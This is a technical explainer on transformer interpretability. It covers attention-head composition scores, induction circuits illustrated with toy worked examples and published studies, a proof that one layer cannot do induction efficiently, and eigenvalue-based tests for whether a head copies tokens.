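$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F} .$$

$W$ is $W_{OV,1}$, the matrix the earlier head writes with. $R$ is the matrix the later head reads with: $W_{QK,2}$ for K-composition, $W_{QK,2}^T$ for Q-composition, and $W_{OV,2}$ for V-composition. The score lies between 0 and 1.

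Wang shows that its square is a weighted average of squared cosines:

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,l} p_k\, q_l \cos^2\theta_{kl} .$$

The singular value decomposition gives the writer a set of output directions and the reader a set of input directions. $\theta_{kl}$ is the angle between the reader's $k$-th direction and the writer's $l$-th. The weight $p_k$ is the reader's $k$-th squared singular value divided by the sum of its squared singular values, and $q_l$ is the corresponding weight for the writer's $l$-th direction. Suppose a writer has singular values 3 and 1, which give weights of 0.9 and 0.1. A reader with a single input direction scores 0.95 if that direction matches the writer's stronger one, and 0.32 if it matches the weaker one.

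The formula also gives the chance level. If one head's directions are random in a stream of width $d$, the expected squared cosine between any of them and any of the other head's directions is $1/d$. $C^2$ is a weighted average of these squared cosines, so $E[C^2] = 1/d$ whatever the singular values. For $d = 768$, this corresponds to a $C$ of about 0.036.

A low score doesn't rule out communication between two heads. A score of 1 requires both matrices to have rank 1. If two heads use exactly the same 64 directions, all with equal strength, then $C^2 = 1/64$ and $C$ is only 0.125. If instead they share one of their 64 directions exactly and the rest are orthogonal, then $C^2 = 1/4096$ and $C$ is about 0.016, which is below chance even though the heads can communicate through the shared direction.

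### A bug and its correction

Elhage and colleagues' first plot of these scores showed significant composition of only one kind: K-composition between one first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token, and several induction heads. The plot was wrong. Chris Olah, one of the researchers, later explained that a library they had written for low-rank matrices rearranged products to save time. It moved the last factor of a product to the front, which is safe for eigenvalues but not for Frobenius norms. For K-composition, it should have computed

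$$\|W_{Q,2}^\top W_{K,2} W_{O,1} W_{V,1}\|_F$$

and instead computed either $\|W_{K,2} W_{O,1} W_{V,1} W_{Q,2}^\top\|_F$ or $\|W_{V,1} W_{Q,2}^\top W_{K,2} W_{O,1}\|_F$.

In the earlier two-by-two example, $AB$ is zero but $BA$ has norm 1. If $A$ is the reader and $B$ the writer, $B$ writes only "cat" and $A$ reads only "dog", so nothing gets through and the score should be 0. Multiplying them in the wrong order gives a perfect score of 1 instead. Both products have only zero eigenvalues, so checking the eigenvalues wouldn't reveal the mistake.

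For a previous-token head and an induction head, the library's swapped product happened to measure how much the induction head builds its query from the directions the previous-token head writes into. Induction requires this match, so the faulty plot highlighted induction circuits and filtered out other kinds of composition.

The corrected plot still shows strong K-composition with the previous-token head. It also shows more composition elsewhere, mainly between two of the induction heads and another head that attends to the last several tokens. Because those two induction heads rely on this other head, the circuit is less minimal than it first seemed. The bug affected only this plot and does not change the finding about virtual heads, which is based on measured losses.

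### The Communication Map

Wang applied the same score to whole models: GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, GPT-Neo-125M, and three sizes of Pythia. The map also covers MLP neurons, the embedding and the unembedding, which makes 633 million pairs in GPT-2 Small. To make this feasible, Wang uses a valid version of the shortcut that went wrong in 2021. A squared Frobenius norm is the trace of a longer product, and inside a trace the last factor can move to the front. This reduces the work to 64-by-64 matrices, and the map of GPT-2 Small takes 15 seconds to build.

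For each pair of heads, Wang measures how far $C^2$ lies from $1/d$, in units of the standard deviation of $C^2$ under random rotations that leave the singular values unchanged. The table gives the percentages of pairs at least two standard deviations above and below $1/d$.

| Model | K: above / below | Q: above / below | V: above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 55 / 34 | 61 / 27 | 25 / 65 |
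| GPT-2 Medium | 54 / 28 | 62 / 20 | 25 / 58 |
| GPT-2 Large | 63 / 23 | 70 / 15 | 32 / 51 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 40 / 39 | 48 / 33 | 24 / 57 |
| Pythia-160M | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55 / 14 | 52 / 12 | 27 / 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84 / 4 | 50 / 10 | 31 / 50 |

In randomly initialised models, only 2–3% of pairs fall on each side, so training produces this structure. But when half of all pairs beat chance, we can learn little about any one pair from the fact that it does. Random rotation makes all directions of the stream equally likely. If most heads in a trained model read from and write to a shared set of directions, most pairs will score above chance without any special connection between them.

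In every model, at least half of the pairs score below chance for V-composition, unlike for Q- and K-composition. Wang calls these pairs avoidant and leaves the reason open. The low scores fit the earlier finding that virtual heads contribute little, though a pair can score below chance and still share a narrow channel. Above-chance and below-chance composition also emerge at different times in training. In Pythia-160M, 61% of pairs were above chance for K-composition after 1,000 training steps, and none were below. For V-composition, the share below chance grew from 7% at that point to 63% by the end of training.

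To pick out individual connections, Wang uses a stricter baseline, comparing each pair of heads with other trained pairs of the same composition type, the same number of layers apart. In GPT-2 Small, this selects 1,051 of 28,512 candidates. Head 11 in layer 4 (L4H11, counting from zero) is a known previous-token head. For each of the model's five strongest induction heads, it ranks first as a K-composition writer among the 60 to 84 heads in earlier layers. This is good evidence that scores computed from weights alone can be used to find the connections behind induction.

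Wang then grouped GPT-2 Small's heads into communities with an algorithm that searches for densely linked clusters. One community of 30 heads contained all five induction heads. Wang tested this community by ablation, which here means replacing a head's output with its average. The model was given 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and Wang measured how much lower the loss was on the repeat. This gain can come only from copying.

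| Heads ablated in GPT-2 Small | Copying gain destroyed | Median of matched random sets |
|---|---|---|
| all 30 in the community | 94.7% | 1.9% |
| the five induction heads | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| the other 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| L4H11 alone | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| the other 24, without L4H11 | 13.5% | 5.6% |

L4H11 is the top-ranked writer into every induction head, yet removing it barely reduces copying. Removing the other 24 heads also has little effect, but removing all 25 eliminates most of the copying. This is probably because other heads in the community can perform the same function when L4H11 is missing. Whatever the explanation, a head's rank on the map doesn't predict the effect of removing it.

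The result holds up well in GPT-2 Medium, where ablating the community destroys 93.4% of the gain, compared with 2.0% for random sets. It is less clear in Pythia-2.8B, where the community contains 443 of 1,024 heads. In GPT-Neo, ablating random sets of the same size and layers destroys 97.1% of the gain, so the experiment provides no evidence for the result in that model, and Wang reports this as a caveat.

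Wang also pooled the scores of all heads to find the directions of the stream that heads use most. From the top ten, Wang took the two most tied to position rather than token content and removed them from the stream at every layer. The next table compares this with removing the two directions along which the stream varies most on ordinary text. Each cell gives the share of the copying gain destroyed and the rise in loss on ordinary text, in nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms).

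| Model | Wang's two directions | Two directions of greatest variation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 92.3%, +1.6 | 87.4%, +7.0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 82.5%, +3.4 | 88.5%, +7.7 |
| GPT-2 Large | 81.8%, +1.3 | 86.6%, +3.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 95.8%, +8.1 | 42.0%, +3.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9%, +9.7 | 78.0%, +7.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5%, +8.6 | 84.5%, +8.2 |

Deleting two random directions destroys at most 3% of the gain. Wang calls the chosen pair "induction-critical", but the loss figures make that hard to accept for Pythia. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so after a rise of 8 to 10 nats the model predicts ordinary text about as badly as guesswork, having lost nearly all its abilities and not only copying. The damage in GPT-2 is more selective, although after a rise of 1.6 nats the model still typically gives the correct token only a fifth of its former probability.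 Pythia has no matrix of position vectors to read, so Wang had to estimate position directions from the running model.

### Other measures of overlap

The composition score gives most weight to directions with large singular values. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, argue that a few dominant directions can therefore hide how much two heads overlap overall. Their projection kernel ignores singular values. For K-composition, it takes the 64-dimensional subspace that the earlier head's $W_O$ writes to and the one that the later head's $W_K$ reads from, and computes

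$$PK = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i ,$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the principal angles between them. (The first is the smallest angle between any two directions in the two subspaces, the second is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those, and so on.) If the subspaces share 10 directions and are otherwise perpendicular, the kernel is 10. For random subspaces in GPT-2 Small it averages $64^2/768$, or about 5.3.

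The two measures mostly agree across all pairs in GPT-2 Small, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. But among the pairs that matter most, those in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19.

Yamagiwa and colleagues tested which measure better identifies 36 heads with known roles, most of them from a circuit earlier researchers traced for the full-sentence version of the name task. They ranked pairs of heads by score and computed the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if the known heads all come first. Since 36 of the 144 heads count as known, a random ranking would score about 0.25.

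| Measure | Q | K | V | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |

On average, the composition score is only slightly better than a random ranking. The projection kernel also had a higher average than the composition score in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. But the test measures how well each score finds heads from essentially one task, and Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that the composition score may detect other relationships that the labels don't include.

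There is also a good argument for keeping the singular values. A head may have a key direction that none of its queries ever match, so anything written there has no effect on attention. The composition score gives such a direction no weight, as Wang points out, while the projection kernel counts it in full. The kernel measures how much space the heads share, but the score comes closer to measuring how much signal one could pass to the other.

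Measured by the projection kernel, L4H11 and its neighbour L4H7 overlap strongly with the keys of many later heads, not only those of induction heads. This is true of L4H7 even though it mostly attends to its own position. L4H11 may therefore rank first partly because it writes to a subspace that many later heads read from.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, had already found the composition score "largely noisy and uninterpretable" in GPT-2 Small. Pairs of heads known to interact in the name-task circuit did not reliably score higher than random pairs. This can happen because the score averages over 64 directions on each side, so a channel one or two dimensions wide barely affects it. Splitting each head into its singular-vector components gave Merullo and colleagues a much clearer signal for Q- and V-composition, but not for K-composition. K-composition is also the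 type on which the whole-matrix score does best in Yamagiwa and colleagues' test, and the type for which Wang recovered the induction wiring. The score seems to be a reasonable tool for finding induction circuits but a poor one for finding circuits in general.

### A possible channel

Even a perfect measure of overlap would not show whether a model uses the channel, which is why Wang describes the map as showing "potential connectivity, not traffic". The composition score covers every input head 1 could receive, including ones that never occur. It leaves out both heads' attention patterns, so it can be high even when head 2 never attends to the positions where head 1 wrote something useful. It also leaves out anything that components between the two heads add to the same directions.

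Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, compared potential with activity. For each pair of heads, they added up the norms of the three matrix products, without dividing by the sizes of the factors. They then ran the model on ordinary text and measured how strongly the two heads' output lengths rose and fell together, after correcting for the length of the stream. Across all pairs, the two measures had a correlation of −0.03 in GPT-2 Small, 0.00 in Pythia-160M and 0.075 in Llama-3.1-8B. The correlation was sometimes higher within parts of a model, reaching 0.40 in the early layers of Pythia-160M.

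This result means that these weight scores, taken over a whole model, carry almost no information about which heads are active together. It doesn't show that the channels are unused. Two heads can be active together because they respond to the same words, and one head can influence another's attention without their output lengths varying together. Leaving the norms undivided also lets heads with large weights dominate.

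Llama-3.1-8B uses grouped-query attention, and Li and colleagues found that heads in the same group have nearly identical K- and V-composition scores with earlier heads. Several high scores within a group may therefore amount to one finding, as with tests for copying.

Finding out which channels carry information requires running the model on particular text. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) ranks the earlier heads that feed a given head in GPT-2 Small on prompts from the name task. In 98% of cases, previous-token heads were among the inputs to the induction head it examined, with a median rank of 4. When the ranking included layer 0, two heads that detect repeated tokens almost always ranked at the top. They ranked just as high on control prompts in which no name repeats, because they write something at every position, so their high rank is not evidence that the model uses them to detect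 the repeated name.

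## The two-head induction circuit, step by step

The best-studied use of K-composition is the induction circuit. If the current token is A, and B came right after A earlier in the text, the circuit predicts B. Researchers write this as [A][B] … [A] → [B].

A one-layer model can also copy, but only by using learned statistics about which tokens follow which. Its expanded QK matrix has one fixed score for each pair of tokens, so a head attends from "Barack" back to "Obama" only if training gave that pair a high score. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) uses the example "Granny Susie comes tomorrow. I love Granny". A one-layer head might have learned that names follow "Granny", but this doesn't help it choose between Susie and Peter if the text mentions both. An induction head attends to "Susie" because "Susie" came after the earlier "Granny".

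Elhage and colleagues tested this on a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right tokens, even though statistics learned in training don't help predict a random sequence. Their one-layer models did something similar only for words that the tokenizer sometimes splits. For example, some heads attend from "R" to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph". The model can learn this in training because the link between "R" and " Ralph" is the same in every text.

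### The circuit

This example uses a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, and a residual stream of nine numbers, split into three blocks of three. The first block holds the current token, the second is reserved for the previous token, and the unembedding reads only the third. The three tokens have orthogonal directions within each block.

1. **The previous-token head**, in the first layer, attends from each position to the one before it. It copies the token in the first block there into the second block here. In A B C A, B's position now holds B in its first block and A in its second.
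2. **The induction head's QK matrix**, in a later layer, compares the first block at the destination with the second block at each source. The score is high wherever the source's predecessor equals the current token.
3. **The induction head's OV matrix** copies the first block at that source into the third block at the destination, which raises the logit of B.

The head attends to the token after the match because the keys are shifted by one position. The copy of A that it matches is stored at B's position.

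Elhage and colleagues write the corresponding term in the attention score as $\text{Id} \otimes A^{\text{prev}} \otimes W$. $\text{Id}$ means that the query uses the token at the destination itself, $A^{\text{prev}}$ moves each token's information one position forward on the key side, and $W$ compares the two. With $t_i$ as the one-hot vector for the token at position $i$, the term is

$$s_{ij} = \sum_m A^{\text{prev}}_{jm}\, t_i^\top W\, t_m = t_i^\top W\, t_{j-1}, \qquad W = W_E^\top W_{QK,2}\, W_{OV,1}\, W_E .$$

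The second equality holds when the first head puts all its attention on the previous position. $W$ is a table with the current token in the rows and the source's predecessor in the columns, and induction needs its diagonal entries to be the large ones. (Elhage and colleagues checked this, and the copying by the OV matrix, with eigenvalues.)

### A worked example

Suppose the input so far is A B C A, and the last A is the destination. Suppose also that a match adds 5 to the attention score and the OV matrix copies with a gain of 4.

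| Source | Predecessor | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| B | A | 5 | 0.980 |
| C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| A (the destination) | C | 0 | 0.007 |

The attention to B is $e^5/(e^5+3) \approx 0.98$. Multiplying this by 4 adds 3.92 to B's logit. A's logit increases by 0.05, summed over two positions, and C's by 0.03. If all other contributions to the logits are equal, B's probability is 0.96.

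The same values would have much less effect in a real model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and all other logits at zero, adding 3.92 to B's logit gives B a probability of only about 0.001, and raising that to one half requires a gain of about 11. Long texts also dilute attention. With one match among 1,000 positions, a match strength of 5 gives B only 0.13 of the attention, and raising that back to 0.98 requires a strength of 10.8.

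The toy head also gives a poor result when nothing matches. After A B C, where C is new, all the attention scores are zero, so the head spreads its attention evenly and raises the logits of all three tokens. The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied avoid this by attending to a special token at the start of the text, which has little effect on the output.

The next table shows what happens to the original example when one part of the circuit changes.

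| Change | Attention from the last A | B | A | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.98 on B | 3.92 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| remove the previous-token head | 0.25 on each position | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| put both heads in the same layer | 0.25 on each position | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| make the first head attend to its own position | 0.50 on each A | 0.01 | 3.97 | 0.01 |
| store token and predecessor in one shared block | 0.98 on itself | 0.05 | 3.97 | 3.95 |
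| make the OV matrix read the predecessor | 0.98 on B | 0.03 | 3.92 | 0.03 |
| remove the OV matrix | 0.98 on B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the previous-token head, the model favours A only because A occurs twice. Moving both heads into one layer has the same effect, because the second head reads the stream before the first has written to it. The shared block fails because the last position holds both A and C, and matches itself best. In the bottom two rows, the prediction is wrong even though the attention pattern is perfect.

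### The circuit in a trained model

Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, analyzed this circuit in a 12-layer model with 127 million parameters and rotary position embeddings, and found that it involved more than two heads. Three first-layer heads copied each token within its own position, two previous-token heads passed this information to the next position, and four induction heads did the matching. The first MLP was also essential, because it wrote nearly the same vector at every position.

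That constant vector is how a previous-token head can ignore the words and attend by distance. If the query and key are the same everywhere, the rotary score depends only on the distance back, $\Delta$:

$$\ell(\Delta) = \sum_{p=1}^{32} A_p \cos(\theta_p \Delta - \varphi_p),$$

where $\theta_p$ is the rotation speed of coordinate pair $p$, and $A_p$ and $\varphi_p$ come from the weights. The fast pairs put the peak at distance one, and the slow pairs lower the score at every distance, which leaves only the peak above zero. The induction heads did most of their matching on slow pairs, which hardly change over short distances and can therefore compare content.

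On random sequences repeated once, one induction head gave the correct source an average attention of 0.70. Removing both previous-token heads cut this to 0.01, as the toy example predicts. Setting the MLP's output to zero cut it to 0.03. Replacing that output with its average instead gave 0.80, so the head needed only the average output from the MLP.

Fittschen and colleagues then built the circuit by hand in a randomly initialised model, using statistics measured on the trained model but none of its weights. Before any training, the four induction heads scored 0.74 to 0.81 on the same test. After training on 30 million words, the model had a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 70.5, compared with 88.4 from an ordinary random start. These results are strong evidence that the mechanism works as described, at least for exact repeats with a one-token match, the only case the built circuit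 handles.

### Longer and looser matches

Barez and colleagues describe the two kinds of head as sufficient for induction in a small two-layer model. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports more complicated results. The experiments used a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, on text whose last token made induction especially useful. Replacing the two induction heads' outputs with their outputs on unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The experimenters then gave the heads correct information only along the routes in the simple account, and measured how much of the 0.053 increase this reversed.

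| Restriction on the induction heads | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| values use only the source token's embedding | 90% |
| keys use only what the previous-token head copies from one position back | 79% |
| queries use only the current token's embedding | 51% |
| all three together | 35% |

Allowing for the average behaviour of the other first-layer heads raised the total to 62%. Letting queries and keys also depend on the last three tokens raised it to 76%. Much of the rest came from first-layer heads that attend to all earlier copies of the current token. Those copies have the same embedding, so a version that treated these heads as attending to their own position recovered 86%. The simple circuit is part of what the induction heads do, but it approximates their full behaviour poorly, particularly for the queries.

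A longer match is more informative than a one-token match. Elhage and colleagues found other two-layer models with a first-layer head that attends slightly further back than the previous token. They suggest that this head creates a term $A^{-1} \otimes A^{-2} \otimes W$, which compares the token before the destination with the token two before the source. Suppose the text is X A B Y A C X A. A one-token match gives B and C a score of 5 each, and each gets 0.49 of the attention. If the new term also adds 5 for a match, B's score rises to 10 and its attention to 0.99, because only B came after X A.

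A weaker match strength spreads attention more evenly. If each matching token adds 1 instead of 5, B gets 0.46 of the attention, C gets 0.17, and every other position gets 0.06. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer circuit can use this effect to blend predictions from longer and shorter contexts, much as older statistical language models did when a long phrase was too rare to count reliably. Trained transformers matched the theory. When the text began with a start token, they also used it for pseudocounts, which leave a small probability for continuations that have not yet occurred.

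Tokens can also match when their meanings are only similar. $W$ need not be diagonal, and an off-diagonal entry lets one token match another. Kamath and colleagues found this kind of match when Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Aunt" with "Sally". Earlier heads copied information about "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", where it became a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. Later heads matched on that feature and also tended to attend to names more generally. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature in the later heads' keys, the model predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally".

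Even the previous-token step depended on content, since the heads matched first names with the titles before them. For "Aunt Mary Sue … Aunt Mary", two matches contributed separately: "Mary" with "token after Mary", and the aunt-or-uncle feature with itself. This is still a shift followed by a match, but both steps are more complex than in the toy circuit. *some common confusion about induction heads* notes that "induction head" can refer to a demonstrated mechanism in small models but is usually a label for behaviour in larger ones.

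The shift can also run the other way. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) studied small masked diffusion models, which fill in blanked-out tokens using text on both sides, and found one main previous-token head and one main next-token head in the first layer. When the two sides of a blank suggested different answers, removing either head moved the prediction towards the answer supported by the other head.

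### A second route, by position arithmetic

Some models add position vectors to the embeddings, so the residual stream contains each token's position as well as its identity. This permits a different algorithm based on Q-composition:

1. A first-layer head attends from the current token to earlier copies of it, and brings back their position vectors.
2. The later head's $W_Q$ shifts these vectors forward by one position. With sinusoidal position vectors, $p_{m+1} = R\,p_m$ for a fixed rotation $R$, so one matrix does this for every position.
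3. The later head attends to the source whose own position vector matches, and copies its token.

In A B C A, the first head attends to the A at position 1, and the shifted query matches position 2, where B is. But the last A also matches itself. If the first head splits its attention evenly between the two A's, half of the query points to position 5, which doesn't exist yet. Assuming orthogonal position vectors, B's score is then 2.5 instead of 5, and the second head's attention to B is 0.80.

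An induction head of this kind can have the same attention pattern as one that uses shifted keys, but it doesn't need a previous-token head. Neither Elhage and colleagues' models nor models with standard rotary embeddings can use this algorithm in its direct form, because they don't add position embeddings to the residual stream.

### Why one layer is not enough

Both algorithms need one head to finish before another starts. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that a one-layer model can avoid this only by being very large. Their task is to output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a special symbol if there was none. A one-layer model with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of precision that solves it for every sequence of length $n$ must satisfy

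$$hmp = \Omega(n),$$

meaning that $hmp$ grows at least in proportion to $n$. This holds even with only three symbols.

The proof turns the model into a communication game. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, and Bob has a number that picks out one of them. Alice sends Bob a single message, and he must work out that bit from it. Because she doesn't know which bit he needs, she has to send at least $k$ bits.

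Alice and Bob now build a sequence together. They put a marker before each of Alice's bits: "?" for the bit Bob wants and 0 for the others. They then add another "?" at the end. If Alice has 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second bit, the sequence is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?, and the correct output is 0.

In a one-layer model, each token's key and value depend only on that token and its position. Alice can therefore compute her tokens' share of each head's weighted average without knowing Bob's markers. For each head, she sends her weighted average and the logarithm of her total weight, which takes $mp$ bits up to a constant. Bob adds his share and reads off the answer. The whole message has about $hmp$ bits, and it must have at least $k = (n-1)/2$ bits.

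The argument fails with two layers, because the first layer can copy each marker into the position of the bit after it, as a previous-token head does. The second layer's keys at those positions then depend on Bob's information, so Alice can't compute her share alone. With two layers, constant $h$ and $m$ are enough, and $p$ needs to grow only with the logarithm of $n$.

The theorem holds for any position encoding, any functions for queries, keys and values, and any further computation at each position after attention, so adding an MLP doesn't help. But it only describes how the required model size grows with context length. A layer with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16 bits has $hmp$ of about 147,000, while a context of 2,048 tokens requires a message of only about 1,000 bits. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a one-layer solution at that size, and the failure of real one-layer models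 to learn induction needs separate evidence.

### What two layers can represent, and what they learn

*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each, and no MLPs, are enough to implement the basic induction rule. As in the toy circuit, the first layer needs only relative position and the second needs only to compare content. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes that the task has several variants, each with a slightly different solution.

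Matching the last $k$ tokens is harder. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) studies sequences from a Markov chain of order $k$, in which the next symbol's probabilities depend only on the last $k$ symbols. The model should find every earlier place where the same $k$ symbols occurred and count which symbols came next. With one head per layer, the best earlier construction needed three layers, but the paper's construction needs two for any $k$.

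Its first head attends to the previous $k$ positions with weights proportional to 3, 9, 27 and so on, giving the oldest token the most. For $k = 2$, the result at position $n$ is

$$v_n = \frac{3\,e_{x_{n-1}} + 9\,e_{x_{n-2}}}{12},$$

where $e_x$ is the one-hot vector for symbol $x$. The unequal weights record the order, so "A B" and "B A" give different vectors. The second layer has to compare $v_n$ at each source with a vector $u_T$ for the last two tokens at the destination, including the current one. Earlier constructions used another head to compute this. Here the MLP between the layers extracts the oldest token from $v_T$, subtracts it, and adds the current token:

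$$u_T = \frac{e_{x_T} + 12\,v_T - 9\,e_{x_{T-2}}}{4} = \frac{e_{x_T} + 3\,e_{x_{T-1}}}{4}.$$

After normalisation, $u_T$ and $v_n$ have a cosine similarity of 1 only if the two contexts are identical.

The proof establishes that suitable weights exist, but they may be hard to find by training or hard to use. For $k = 5$, take two contexts of distinct tokens that differ only in the most recent one. Their vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.99986, so a gap of 5 in the attention score requires multiplying the similarity by about 37,000. *What One Cannot, Two Can* acknowledges that gradient descent might not find such a solution. It proves successful learning only for $k = 1$, in a reduced model that takes the MLP's output as already correct. This model trains only the first layer's position scores and a single attention strength, one after the other. In a trained two-layer model with $k =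 3$, the first head's attention increased over the previous three positions and fell to zero beyond them, as in the construction. This is encouraging for small $k$, but it doesn't establish that the MLP performs the same subtraction.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) provides more direct evidence that trained first-layer heads affect the output through the second layer. Removing their direct contribution to the output, while keeping the second layer's attention patterns and values unchanged, lowered accuracy from 99.99% to 99.98%. Earlier in training, this contribution helped.

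### A check without words

Gonon and colleagues designed the Gaussian Match-and-Copy task to make learned associations useless. Each context is a list of random vectors followed by a query, which is correlated with one vector at a random position in the list. The target is a noisy, transformed copy of the vector after the match. All the context vectors have the same distribution, so only the correlation with the query identifies the match.

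Two-layer transformers learned the task suddenly, with a sharp drop in loss. At the same time, the first-layer heads became previous-token heads and the second-layer heads became induction heads. The best scores were close to 1, whereas attention spread evenly over a context of eight vectors would give about 0.34 on the previous-token score and 0.13 on the match score. The same two kinds of head appeared in models with 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers, and the previous-token heads always came before the induction heads. One-layer models never solved the task.

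These scores measure attention, and Gonon and colleagues did not remove individual heads to test whether the model needed them. But they did freeze a trained model's internal layers and retrain only its input and output embeddings to recall which label had followed a handwritten character. The model reached 90% accuracy with at most a third of the computation needed to train from scratch, so what it had learned was not specific to Gaussian vectors.

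The two kinds of head don't have to be in consecutive layers, because the residual stream carries a head's output to every later layer. In the model that Fittschen and colleagues analyzed, an induction head in layer 5 got 53% of its key through a previous-token head in layer 1. Gonon and colleagues also infer that the layers must be consecutive, which is too strict.

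## When an output-value matrix counts as copying

An induction head that attends to the right token still has to copy it. In the nine-number toy circuit this was easy to see, because the OV matrix only moved the token from one block of the stream to another. In a trained head, attending to "Obama" changes the logit of every token in the vocabulary. Elhage and colleagues wanted a single number that would identify copying heads automatically, but found it hard to decide what it should measure.

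### The candidate tests

Let $M = W_U W_{OV} W_E$ be a head's expanded OV matrix, with source tokens in the columns as before. There are four main ways to decide whether $M$ copies:

1. Its eigenvalues are mostly positive. The eigenvalue score, $\sum_i \lambda_i / \sum_i |\lambda_i|$, is 1 if every nonzero eigenvalue is a positive real number and −1 if every one is negative.
2. Its trace is positive, so tokens raise their own logits on average.
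3. Its diagonal entries are positive, so each token raises its own logit.
4. The attended token ranks first among all the tokens whose logits change, or at least in the top $k$.

An eigenvector $v$ here is a combination of tokens. If $Mv = \lambda v$ and $\lambda$ is positive, attending to that combination raises its own logits. Most eigenvectors have both positive and negative entries, so they often represent two opposed sets of tokens, such as singular and plural words. Attending to tokens in one set raises the logits of that set and lowers those of the other.

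The eigenvalue score weights eigenvalues by size, although Adhikari describes it as the fraction that are positive. If the eigenvalues are 9, −1 and −1, only a third are positive, but the score is 0.64. Complex eigenvalues move the score away from 1, but it stays real because they come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel in the numerator.

### Why the eigenvalues add up to the diagonal

The first three tests are connected. The eigenvalues are the roots of the polynomial $\det(\lambda I - M)$, so

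$$\det(\lambda I - M) = (\lambda - \lambda_1)(\lambda - \lambda_2)\cdots(\lambda - \lambda_n),$$

and the coefficient of $\lambda^{n-1}$ is $-\sum_i \lambda_i$. One can also expand the determinant directly, as a sum of products that each take one entry from every row and every column. A product that misses one diagonal entry has to miss at least two, so it contains $\lambda$ at most $n-2$ times. That leaves only the product of all the diagonal entries, $(\lambda - M_{11})\cdots(\lambda - M_{nn})$, in which the coefficient of $\lambda^{n-1}$ is $-\sum_a M_{aa}$. The two coefficients must be equal, so

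$$\sum_i \lambda_i = \sum_a M_{aa} = \text{tr}\,M .$$

The numerator of the eigenvalue score is therefore the trace, the sum of every token's effect on its own logit, so the score is positive exactly when the trace is. Elhage and colleagues call such a matrix "copying on average", though it may not copy most tokens. If 1,000 tokens raise their own logits by 60 and the other 49,000 lower theirs by 1, the trace is 11,000, although 98% of tokens make themselves less likely to be predicted.

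### From 50,000 rows to 64

Nobody needs to build the full matrix to find its eigenvalues. Split it at its narrowest point, as $M = AB$, with $A = W_U W_O$ (50,000 by 64) and $B = W_V W_E$ (64 by 50,000). If $ABv = \lambda v$ and $\lambda$ is not zero, multiplying both sides by $B$ gives

$$BA\,(Bv) = \lambda\,(Bv).$$

$Bv$ can't be zero, since $ABv$ would then be zero too. So $\lambda$ is also an eigenvalue of

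$$BA = W_V\,(W_E W_U)\,W_O ,$$

which is a 64-by-64 matrix. The same argument works in the other direction. All the other eigenvalues of $M$, at least 49,936 of them, are zero and don't affect the score. The product $W_E W_U$ is the same for every head, so a researcher can compute it once per model.

The smaller matrix has the same trace as $M$ but not the same diagonal entries. The diagonal test requires multiplying row $a$ of $A$ by column $a$ of $B$, which takes 64 multiplications per token, or 3.2 million for the whole vocabulary. The ranking test requires a full column of $M$ for every source token, which takes 3.2 million multiplications per token, so it makes sense to test a random sample.

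### The tests on small matrices

The tests agree on easy cases and disagree on others. The last two columns of the table count the tokens that pass.

| Rows of $M$ | Eigenvalues | Score | Trace | Raise their own logit | Rank first when attended to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2, 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 (tied) |
| (−1, 2), (−3, 4) | 1, 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
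| (−1, −3), (2, 4) | 1, 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) | 1, −0.5 ± 0.87i | 0 | 0 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| (1, 0, 2), (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) | 3, ±1.73i | 0.46 | 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| (−1, 0), (0, −1) | −1, −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

The identity matrix passes every test. Its negative fails them all, as does the three-token shift, in which each token raises the logit of the next token in a ring. But if each token raises its own logit by 1 and the next token's by 2, the matrix passes the trace and diagonal tests even though it always favours the wrong token.

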